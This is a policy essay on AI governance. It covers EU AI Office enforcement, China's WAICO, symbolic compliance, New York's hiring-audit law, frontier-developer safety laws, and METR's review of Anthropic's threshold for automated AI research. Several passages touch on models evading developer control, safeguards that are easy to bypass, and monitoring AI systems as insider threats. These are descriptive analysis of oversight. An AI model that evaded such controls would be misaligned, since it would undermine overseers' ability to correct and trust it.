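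Even an institution that enforces two laws can't always combine the information it gathers under each. The Commission, which includes the AI Office, enforces both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act against X. According to the amendment's recitals, it may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. This protects companies from investigators who demand documents for one purpose and use them for another. But the Commission could also find evidence about Grok in an AI Act inspection and be unable to use it in its Digital Services Act case without X's consent. A lead authority under this restriction would have less information to work with than its supporters would want.

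The Office's resources are another weakness. The amendment calls for adequate funding and enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but it sets no budget or staff number and leaves funding to the EU's normal budget process. The Office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules, but this doesn't fund the routine checks that might uncover unreported problems.

The AI Office's place inside the Commission also raises doubts about its independence. EU law requires data protection authorities to be completely independent, but the Office supervises developers from within a body that also promotes the European AI industry and conducts trade negotiations. Officials could be pressed to delay a case against an American developer during trade talks, or to treat a European developer leniently. A separate agency would face less of this pressure, but its decisions would carry less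 political weight.

### A rival centre at world level

Countries that dislike an international lead authority can create another one. China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. By November it had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). An August membership list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but no G7 or EU country. WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026).

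WAICO has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. According to SESEC, its priorities are to build AI skills and access in developing countries, match technology suppliers with countries that need the technology, and support the UN's work on AI. They do not include writing binding safety rules. WAICO has chosen wide membership over strict obligations, since any state can join without first accepting such obligations.

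Before the signing, Guey and colleagues found that no established multilateral body was open to every state regardless of its political values and also focused on development. They interpret WAICO as "competitive regime creation", an international relations term for dissatisfied states building a new institution to challenge the rules of existing ones. They think it could become the basis for a second centre of power in AI governance, organised around sovereignty and development.

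It is uncertain how strong a rival the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) will become. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, expected China to use WAICO to build agreement among members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that WAICO competes with the EU for influence over global norms. The researcher Veronika Blablová thinks it seems mostly to bring together AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. If Blablová is right, WAICO does not yet overlap much with bodies that work on safety.

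Safety could suffer later if the two centres endorsed different tests for the same risk. A developer could then pass the easier test and present its model as internationally approved, and no higher body could rule that the test was inadequate. But a second centre could also influence developers that the first cannot. Blablová points to studies finding that the safeguards on some leading Chinese models are easier to bypass than those on comparable Western ones. Those models are spreading quickly because they are cheap and anyone can download them. If WAICO persuaded their developers to test more rigorously, it could reduce a risk over which the G7 has little influence.

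### Would one authority be easier to capture?

A single authority lets lobbyists concentrate their efforts in one place. Cihon and colleagues cite the World Health Organization, a central institution that critics accused of yielding to undue corporate influence during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. An AI authority may be especially vulnerable to capture because so few companies make the most capable models. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a think-tank report that Amazon and Microsoft supported, argues that a state can more easily monitor a small number of powerful companies, but that their power also leaves the state open to capture.

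Supporters of a lead authority can reply that small regulators are vulnerable in a different way. A national authority with two AI specialists may have to accept a developer's explanation of its own model because nobody on staff can check it. A larger body can hire people who can test the model themselves. This is a good argument for pooling expertise, but pooling works only if the lead authority gets the staff, and it does little to protect against political pressure from above.

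Openness helps more. The AI Office must publish its decisions when it finds a breach or makes a company's commitments binding, so outsiders can criticise a lenient settlement. But a captured regulator may never open a case. The Office must give a national authority its reasons for turning down a request, but the amendment doesn't require it to publish them, so Parliament and the press could miss a pattern of refusals.

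The Office's exclusive authority makes this more serious, because a national authority cannot enforce the AI Act itself after a refusal. It can act only if another law, such as the GDPR, covers the same harm. Exclusive authority does remove any doubt about who should act, which matters if regulators tend to wait for one another. The EU could keep the AI Office in the lead but let national authorities act if the Office missed its four-month deadline or refused without good reason. Companies would then face some risk of contradictory decisions, and a court would have to judge which reasons were good enough.

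## The case that enforcement matters more than the number of rules

The AI Office's powers over Grok will protect people only if its staff use them. The arguments for overlapping rules and for a single set of rules also depend on enforcement, so some people think enforcement matters more than the number of rules. A rule can make a company write a document, but the company has much less reason to change how it builds or uses a system unless someone may check the system against the document. A frontier developer would likewise have much less reason to keep its safety promises if nobody else checked them.

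The earlier model, in which several independent checks together miss few hazards, assumes that each check examines the system. An authority that only confirms that a company has filed a risk report will miss every hazard the report omits. Ten such authorities would catch none of those hazards, while a single authority that tested the system and missed 30% of them would catch 700 in every 1,000. If most AI rules go unverified, merging two of them saves money without reducing safety, and adding another wastes money.

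Enforcement still needs a rule to enforce. More inspectors would not have given Ofcom power over standalone Grok.

### Why documents and conduct drift apart

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects them to, and gain legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival by doing so. These structures may not suit the daily work, so organisations keep the two separate. Close inspection would expose the difference, so they rely instead on "a logic of confidence and good faith".

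This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose the triage vendor sets up an AI risk committee because hospitals ask about one before they buy. The committee approves a list of risks every three months, but the engineers change the tool every week, so the committee's minutes accurately describe a version of the tool that the hospital no longer uses.

Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law. Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) argues that managers and professionals interpret vague legal duties in ways that suit the business, then comply in ways that symbolise change without improving the position of women and minorities. Employers copied the responses that looked most convincing, according to *Organizations and Law*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on two of Edelman's earlier articles. These responses can change the law itself, because once a practice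 is common, lawyers for both sides treat it as normal and courts may eventually accept it as evidence of compliance. This is more likely when the law is ambiguous, outcomes have no clear measure, and intermediaries interpret the law for companies.

Edelman's account holds even if managers mean well. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec was more concerned with companies that would rather not comply. American law often reduces a company's liability if it has an "effective" internal compliance programme. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), Krawiec pointed out that companies can easily imitate the outward signs of such a programme, and that courts and regulators have trouble judging whether it actually works, especially after the event. Under the federal sentencing guidelines of the time, failing to prevent an offence did not by itself prove a programme ineffective.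 A company could therefore continue a profitable illegal practice, buy a programme and face a smaller penalty if caught.

Honest companies also pay for these visible structures, because they need the protection when an employee eventually breaks the law. Krawiec thought most managers were sincere about preventing violations, and did not claim that every cooperative form of regulation must fail. The evidence came from corporate ethics and employment law, so applying it to AI is an extrapolation.

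### What overlap does to an unverified rule

Overlapping rules can make one superficial check look like several real ones. Suppose a certifier reads only the triage vendor's policies, and the vendor sends the certificate to a device authority, a hospital and an insurer. If all three accept the certificate, they have approved a tool that nobody has examined.

A second authority can also solve the problem by testing the statements that the first only reads, and it would not have to test them all. If it tests one statement in ten, chosen at random, a vendor with ten false statements in its file has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of them is tested. Because the vendor can't know which statements will be tested, even a modest amount of testing makes the whole file more reliable.

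### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is one of the best-documented tests of an AI rule that relies on published paperwork. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), employers must have an independent bias audit from the past year, publish information about it, and notify candidates before they use certain software to help decide whom to hire or promote. DCWP enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

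The audit compares how a tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination (the "four-fifths rule"). Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scores 0.3 can comply by publishing the figure, though the employer may still be breaking federal discrimination law.

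For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for the required documents in the autumn of 2023, about four months after the law took effect. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list they had compiled, mostly of employers that had hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships. The students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its pages on two job sites, as a determined applicant might. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The researchers checked the results, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed.

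The study found audit reports from 18 of the 391 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers had published both. These figures cover the law's first months and employers that mostly recruit for professional jobs, so they are a poor guide to compliance today.

The researchers could not conclude that the other 373 employers had broken the law. DCWP interprets the law as covering a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. The law could therefore cover one employer but not another using identical software, depending on how much weight their recruiters gave the score. An employer with no public audit might use no such tool, might have decided that the law didn't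 cover its tool, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.

Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had avoided using them for New York jobs because of the law. This change in conduct would not show up in a count of published audits.

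Overlap with federal law gave employers another reason not to publish their audit results. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue, or attract the attention of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law. The EEOC could act against a discriminatory tool but would not normally see the evidence. DCWP could demand that employers publish the evidence, but Local Law 144 did not let it ban the tool. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

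Wright and colleagues calculated a theoretical maximum penalty of $547,500 a year under Local Law 144, and noted that discrimination cases can cost much more. If an employer thinks it has a 2% chance of paying that maximum, its expected cost is about $11,000. Adding a second law with the same penalty and chance of detection would raise the expected cost to about $22,000, while increasing the chance of detection under the existing law to 50% would raise it to about $274,000.

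### What the state's auditors found

The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The report includes a rare comparison of two official reviews. DCWP had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so gains if employers expect stricter enforcement.

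None of the 17 possible violations has been proven, and several may concern the same company. But even if half were mistaken, DCWP would have missed most of the real ones. The comparison also leaves out every employer that published no audit, because DCWP took the 32 companies from researchers' lists of published audits.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. To find out why, the Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's helpline, about hiring tools. Three quarters of the calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was advised to complain to the employer. DCWP also did not use its own enforcement workbook, and it did not consult the city's technology office when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

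Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller later concluded that the law did allow proactive enforcement, which DCWP rarely used. If the Comptroller is right, the city could have enforced the law much better without passing another rule.

The audit also supports the case for overlap, since a second public body found problems that the first had missed. But the Comptroller supervises DCWP, not employers, and both reviews examined published audits rather than the hiring tools themselves. Determining whether the tools were fair would require a further check.

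DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult technical experts and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though an agency that receives few complaints and doesn't look for violations is unlikely to find such evidence.

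DCWP has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the FTC. In August 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still described enforcement as quiet, but warned employers not to assume it would stay that way. In October, *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (The Chief, 2026) reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. The department also has more money and staff and a new research division, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (WilmerHale, 2026). These changes give DCWP the means to enforce Local Law 144 properly, but they are not yet evidence that hiring has become fairer.

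### Bias audits that revealed little about bias

Stricter enforcement would not have fixed everything. Gerchick and colleagues collected all the Local Law 144 audits they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors. Many of these audits were poor evidence about the tools even when they followed the rules.

The clearest failures involved test data, which the law allows when an employer has too few real applicants for a meaningful analysis. Some audits used software to generate random scores for invented applicants. If the software draws scores the same way for every group, about half of each large group will score above the median and the impact ratios will be near 1, however biased the real tool is. In other test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate. Such cases were uncommon, since only 16% of the reports used any test data, while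 75% used records of real applicants.

Missing data on race or sex was a more common weakness of real records. In 83% of the audits, the auditor left some applicants out of the ratios because their race or sex was unknown. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, so the women's selection rate is 0.9 times the men's, but the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If those 50 were all women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 45 ÷ 150 = 0.3 and their ratio 0.6. If all 50 advanced, the rate would be 95 ÷ 150 = 0.63 and the ratio about 1.27. The audit would report 0.9, but the true ratio could be 0.6, 1.27 or anything in between.

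Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits that disclosed how many people were missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could really be below 0.8. This is a worst case, because it assigns all the missing people to whichever group is being examined. When they instead assumed that the missing people had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

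Employers also shared results. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that probably drew on some of the same analyses. DCI carried out every audit with duplicated results. The law lets employers pool their data, so this may have been legal, but an applicant to one company could not tell how much of the audit concerned that company's own hiring. As with the triage vendor's reused certificate, one audit served as evidence for several employers.

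Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" various standards, including in audits where the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. They attributed only a small share of all the problems they found to breaches of Local Law 144. An agency that enforced the law perfectly would therefore still have approved many uninformative audits. Enforcement matters more than the number of rules only if the rule requires a test that can reveal the harm.

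### Telling theatre from control

An outsider can rarely inspect an AI system but can look for evidence that is hard to fake, such as an auditor's record of failing tools. If one tool in ten should fail, an honest and competent auditor has a 12% chance of passing 20 tools in a row (0.9²⁰), but only a 0.5% chance of passing 50. A long run of passes is therefore suspicious, provided the auditor publishes every verdict. If clients can hide bad results, as some apparently did in New York, even a strict auditor's public record may look spotless.

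Failures found in an audit are stronger evidence that it was rigorous when they have consequences. A company could invent minor faults to make an audit look rigorous, but it probably wouldn't delay an important product or withdraw one from customers just for appearances. The value of a test result also depends on who chose the test cases and whether the tester used the version that customers have. If the company chose the cases and the report doesn't identify the version, the result may have little to do with the product on sale.

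Missing details and replaced reports are also warning signs. Employers must disclose when they first used a hiring tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find that date for 86% of the audits. Some employers or auditors had also posted new reports over old ones at the same web address, so readers could no longer see whether the results had changed. The researchers recommend that the enforcing agency keep a public archive of every version.

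The number of files a regulator has reviewed is a poor guide to how well it enforces the rules. A better test is for someone else to review a sample of the files it cleared, as the Comptroller did. Journalists and campaigners can do something similar by submitting test complaints and tracking what happens to them. Companies and agencies will learn to imitate any sign that outsiders rely on, as Krawiec's argument implies, so unannounced tests are more useful than a published checklist.

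### Paperwork that becomes useful later

The main argument against dismissing paperwork is that a company or regulator may later use it seriously. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's theory, argues that managers' versions of legal duties are not always harmful. A vendor that starts keeping logs only to satisfy an inspector will have records to consult when a patient is hurt. Its compliance officer may also gain enough authority to stop a bad release.

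Local Law 144 offers some support for this. The published audits were weak, but 53% of them reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8, so employers did disclose unflattering results. The audits also gave the Comptroller something to check, and they created work for auditors who might do better tests under a better law. DCWP's new leadership already has a list of possible violations to investigate.

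But this benefit depends on what the paperwork contains. People can reanalyse logs, test results and applicant numbers years later, but they can't learn anything about a company's software from a statement that it values fairness. Records also have to survive until someone wants them, which is another reason for a public archive.

Edelman's work suggests that courts may also come to accept the paperwork as proof. Connecticut based parts of a new law on New York's but requires notices instead of bias audits. Cunningham and Witt report that from October 2027, courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge discrimination claims. This gives employers a reason to test their tools even though the law doesn't require it. It could also let an employer defend itself with an audit based on random numbers, unless the court asks what data the auditor used and what the employer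 changed in response.

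## Do the rules for frontier developers check independently?

Like New York City's law on hiring software, rules for frontier developers depend mostly on documents that companies write about themselves. The main document is the developer's safety framework. Six sets of promises and laws now call for such a framework or for checks on a developer's safety controls. They add separate checks only if outsiders examine the evidence behind the framework.

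### Six instruments, mostly one template

The oldest of the six is a set of commitments that 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework by February 2025, define what level of risk was intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI followed in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act duties behind it are binding, so a developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with them.

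California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act are statutes. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the newest of the rules, is a set of voluntary commitments dating from 29 September 2026. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December.

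| Instrument | Who must comply | What they publish | Who verifies | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | 20 companies that signed | Safety framework | Nobody with formal powers | None | Deadline passed in February 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign; the AI Act binds the others directly | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary | AI Office, which receives fuller versions; outside evaluators in some cases | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
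| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Framework; report on each new model | No required auditor; attorney general enforces | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | No required auditor; attorney general enforces | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Starts 1 January 2027 |
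| Illinois act | Largely as in California | As in California, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit | Independent auditor every year | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Starts 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| White House Accord | Companies that accept it | Unclear | Outside auditors whom the companies hire | None | Auditors due by 31 December 2026; standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 |

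A developer with revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million under the AI Act, but only $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini finds that Illinois took most of its act from California and New York, including the requirements for a framework, reports on new models and regular summaries of risks from a developer's internal use of its own models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard. That should keep costs down, since inconsistent rules seem to cost companies more than duplicate ones. The gain in safety is smaller, because a hazard missing from the framework a developer publishes for California will also be missing from the copy it sends to New York and Illinois.

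Having laws in more states adds enforcers. If California's attorney general is short of staff or reluctant to sue a large local employer, another state's attorney general can pursue the same misleading statement. New York and Illinois also require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. Extra enforcers and faster reporting are useful, but neither lets anyone else examine the developer's test results.

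Illinois goes further with its audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts them with the other two state laws and parts of the AI Act, which generally rely on what developers disclose. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it published. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and take no notes away.

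The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. State officials also receive the redacted copy, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees all the evidence.

But *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits test companies against their own standards. The act lists the subjects that a framework must cover and defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. It lets developers choose which test results would count as a warning. A developer with lax thresholds could therefore pass an audit that a rival with stricter ones failed,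 which gives both a reason to promise less.

### One framework, many recipients

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, so it had already done much of what it promised there. The summit mainly added a public promise that others could hold Anthropic to.

The EU Code requires its signatories, including Anthropic, to send the AI Office their framework and a report on the tests and safeguards for each new model with systemic risk. It also generally requires independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. The AI Office has the legal power to demand further documents and evaluate a model itself. It is the only authority in the table that already has both detailed information from developers and the power to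 test it.

In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. The same tests can support both. California can penalise Anthropic for departing from the compliance framework, but a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may not be enforceable. The state's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk partly fills this gap.

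The New York and Illinois laws will require little new writing. The Illinois act accepts a system card, the long report that developers publish with a new model, if it contains the required information. California has a similar rule. Anthropic should be able to satisfy all three states with one card and a few extra details.

The Accord could bring in an outside auditor a year before Illinois requires one. However, Illinois's audit provisions do not stop a developer from hiring the same firm for both audits. A combined audit would save money but provide only one check instead of two.

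Illinois also lets a developer follow a federal standard instead of the state's if the federal standard is at least equivalent on incident reporting and independent audits. California and New York allow this only for incident reporting. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it breaks Illinois law. This could attach a penalty to federal guidance that otherwise has none, though the Accord's voluntary commitments probably don't meet the conditions.

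A separate federal arrangement may provide a more independent check than any of these documents. An executive order of June 2026 sets up voluntary government reviews of powerful models before release. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, the final order allows 30 days for review, down from 90 in a draft that industry objected to. Government testers with access to a model could find things that its developer missed. Outsiders can't yet judge how well this works. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition urged the president to release the framework for these reviews and objected to a confidential process.

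### Do developers keep their promises?

By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories had published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored those frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents are deadly. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. The scores measure the quality of what developers promise, not whether they keep those promises.

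*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring conduct. It scored what 16 companies had disclosed against a detailed guide based on eight commitments from 2023, forerunners of the Seoul ones. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have good security that they prefer not to describe, but outsiders had almost nothing to check. Both studies came out before SB 53 took effect, so neither can show whether turning promises into law improved adherence.

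The first prominent allegation under that law came in February 2026. According to Fortune, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the framework linked that level to protections against a model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant those protections only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. California's Department of Justice declined to say whether it was investigating.

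SB 53 let the Midas Project compare a published promise with a published system card and point to a possible offence, which it could not have done under the Seoul commitments. The law's weakness is that OpenAI had written the disputed sentence itself, and vague wording helps a company defend itself. Before the release, an auditor like the one Illinois will require could at least have asked how OpenAI's staff understood the sentence.

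The AI Office gained the power to fine model developers only four months ago, so it is too early to judge the Office. The Commission took two years to issue its first fine under the Digital Services Act, against X in December 2025. Until the Office publishes decisions, outsiders will know little about whether it tests what developers send or only files it.

### Anthropic's threshold

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, has examined several of the risk reports in which Anthropic assesses dangers from its models. One of these dangers is that AI could speed up AI research so much that people lose the time or ability to supervise it. METR (2026) judged in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion on this risk. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used its models, and METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse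 to reveal much about the overall danger. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, some of which METR had seen through other work with Anthropic.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the threshold for this risk in Anthropic's policy. One way to meet it is with a model that could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace at which its models improve, so that two years of progress at the old rate happen in one. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than extra staff or computing power, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic writes this threshold itself and can revise it. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published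 in August, lists an update to the threshold among the changes since the previous report.

In the public version of its August report, which covered events up to 15 July, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader of the public version could easily have assumed a much lower figure, such as 1.3.

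In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

METR published this review on 5 November with a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about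 twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence was a score that combined many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October. Given this uncertainty, no outside check could have determined whether Anthropic was at 1.97 or 2.03. But an evaluator could tell readers that the company was close to the threshold, which the public August report had not made clear.

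Doubling the pace of AI progress may require much more than doubling researchers' output, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and the supply of computing power for experiments doesn't speed up, researchers' effective output must rise by the square of the speedup in methods, or four to nine times. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought after reading it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

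Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In its first prospectus, on 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it thought the model had not met the threshold, but was uncertain. The next day, in a second amendment to the prospectus, it disclosed that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The last two statements are compatible, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

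### What each channel added

The August report gave outsiders a definition and a claim to test. METR then compared the public and private versions, which no reader of the public one could have done, and added a second judgement of how close Anthropic was to its threshold. Only the prospectus supplied a formal decision by the company that it had met that threshold.

Securities law was not written for AI safety, but it gives a company a strong reason to be careful about such a decision, because investors can sue over material misstatements in a prospectus. But nobody had necessarily verified the statement. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has ruled on the document's accuracy. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected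 or when. A securities lawyer would also accept a warning that protects the company from lawsuits, whether or not it makes anyone safer.

METR's report did not necessarily force the disclosure five days later. Anthropic had already warned on 2 November, before METR published, that it might soon meet the threshold. But METR had been working with Anthropic's data since August, so the company may have known METR's views well before then. Anthropic's lawyers, newer results or its own forecasts could also explain the change. METR also based its conclusion on an estimate of progress that had already occurred, while Anthropic relied on progress it expected.

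The agreement between METR and Anthropic also does not amount to two independent measurements. METR used Anthropic's records and interviewed its staff, and Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. If the internal benchmarks overstate what the models can do in real research, both organisations could make the same mistake. METR was independent mostly in its judgement and its freedom to disagree, which were enough to expose a misleading emphasis in a public report but would help less against faulty data.

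The frontier laws played no visible part. Since January, SB 53 has required large developers to send summaries, usually every three months, to California's emergency agency of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are confidential, so state officials may have learned of the acceleration before the public did. But Anthropic may not have had to report it. The Illinois act, which follows the California model, defines catastrophic risk in terms of weapons, crimes or cyberattacks without human supervision, and models that evade control. The definition doesn't include faster research, although that could make all of these dangers happen sooner.

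The AI Act has a different limitation, because it applies mainly to models that companies place on the EU market. Much of the evidence of acceleration came from unreleased Anthropic models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

All this disclosure has not yet produced a measurable safety outcome. Anthropic's policy for this stage includes plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for threats from insiders (including AI systems), and test its models' alignment more systematically. On 10 November Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. If it carries out those plans, the threshold will have changed how the company works.

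### Access by permission

METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the work, but it depended on the company for information. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that redactions had affected its findings, and it regretted that readers had to rely so heavily on its judgement.

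That reason for secrecy may be legitimate. If the evidence explains how to speed up AI research, publishing it could increase the risk that the threshold addresses. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. The redactions also protect Anthropic from criticism, and outsiders can't tell how much of the hidden material is dangerous and how much is merely embarrassing.

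The terms also vary from one review to the next. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report, without the wider data that their METR colleagues received. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Still, an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to choose its words carefully. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could also have requested an outside review of the August report, but it had not done so, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

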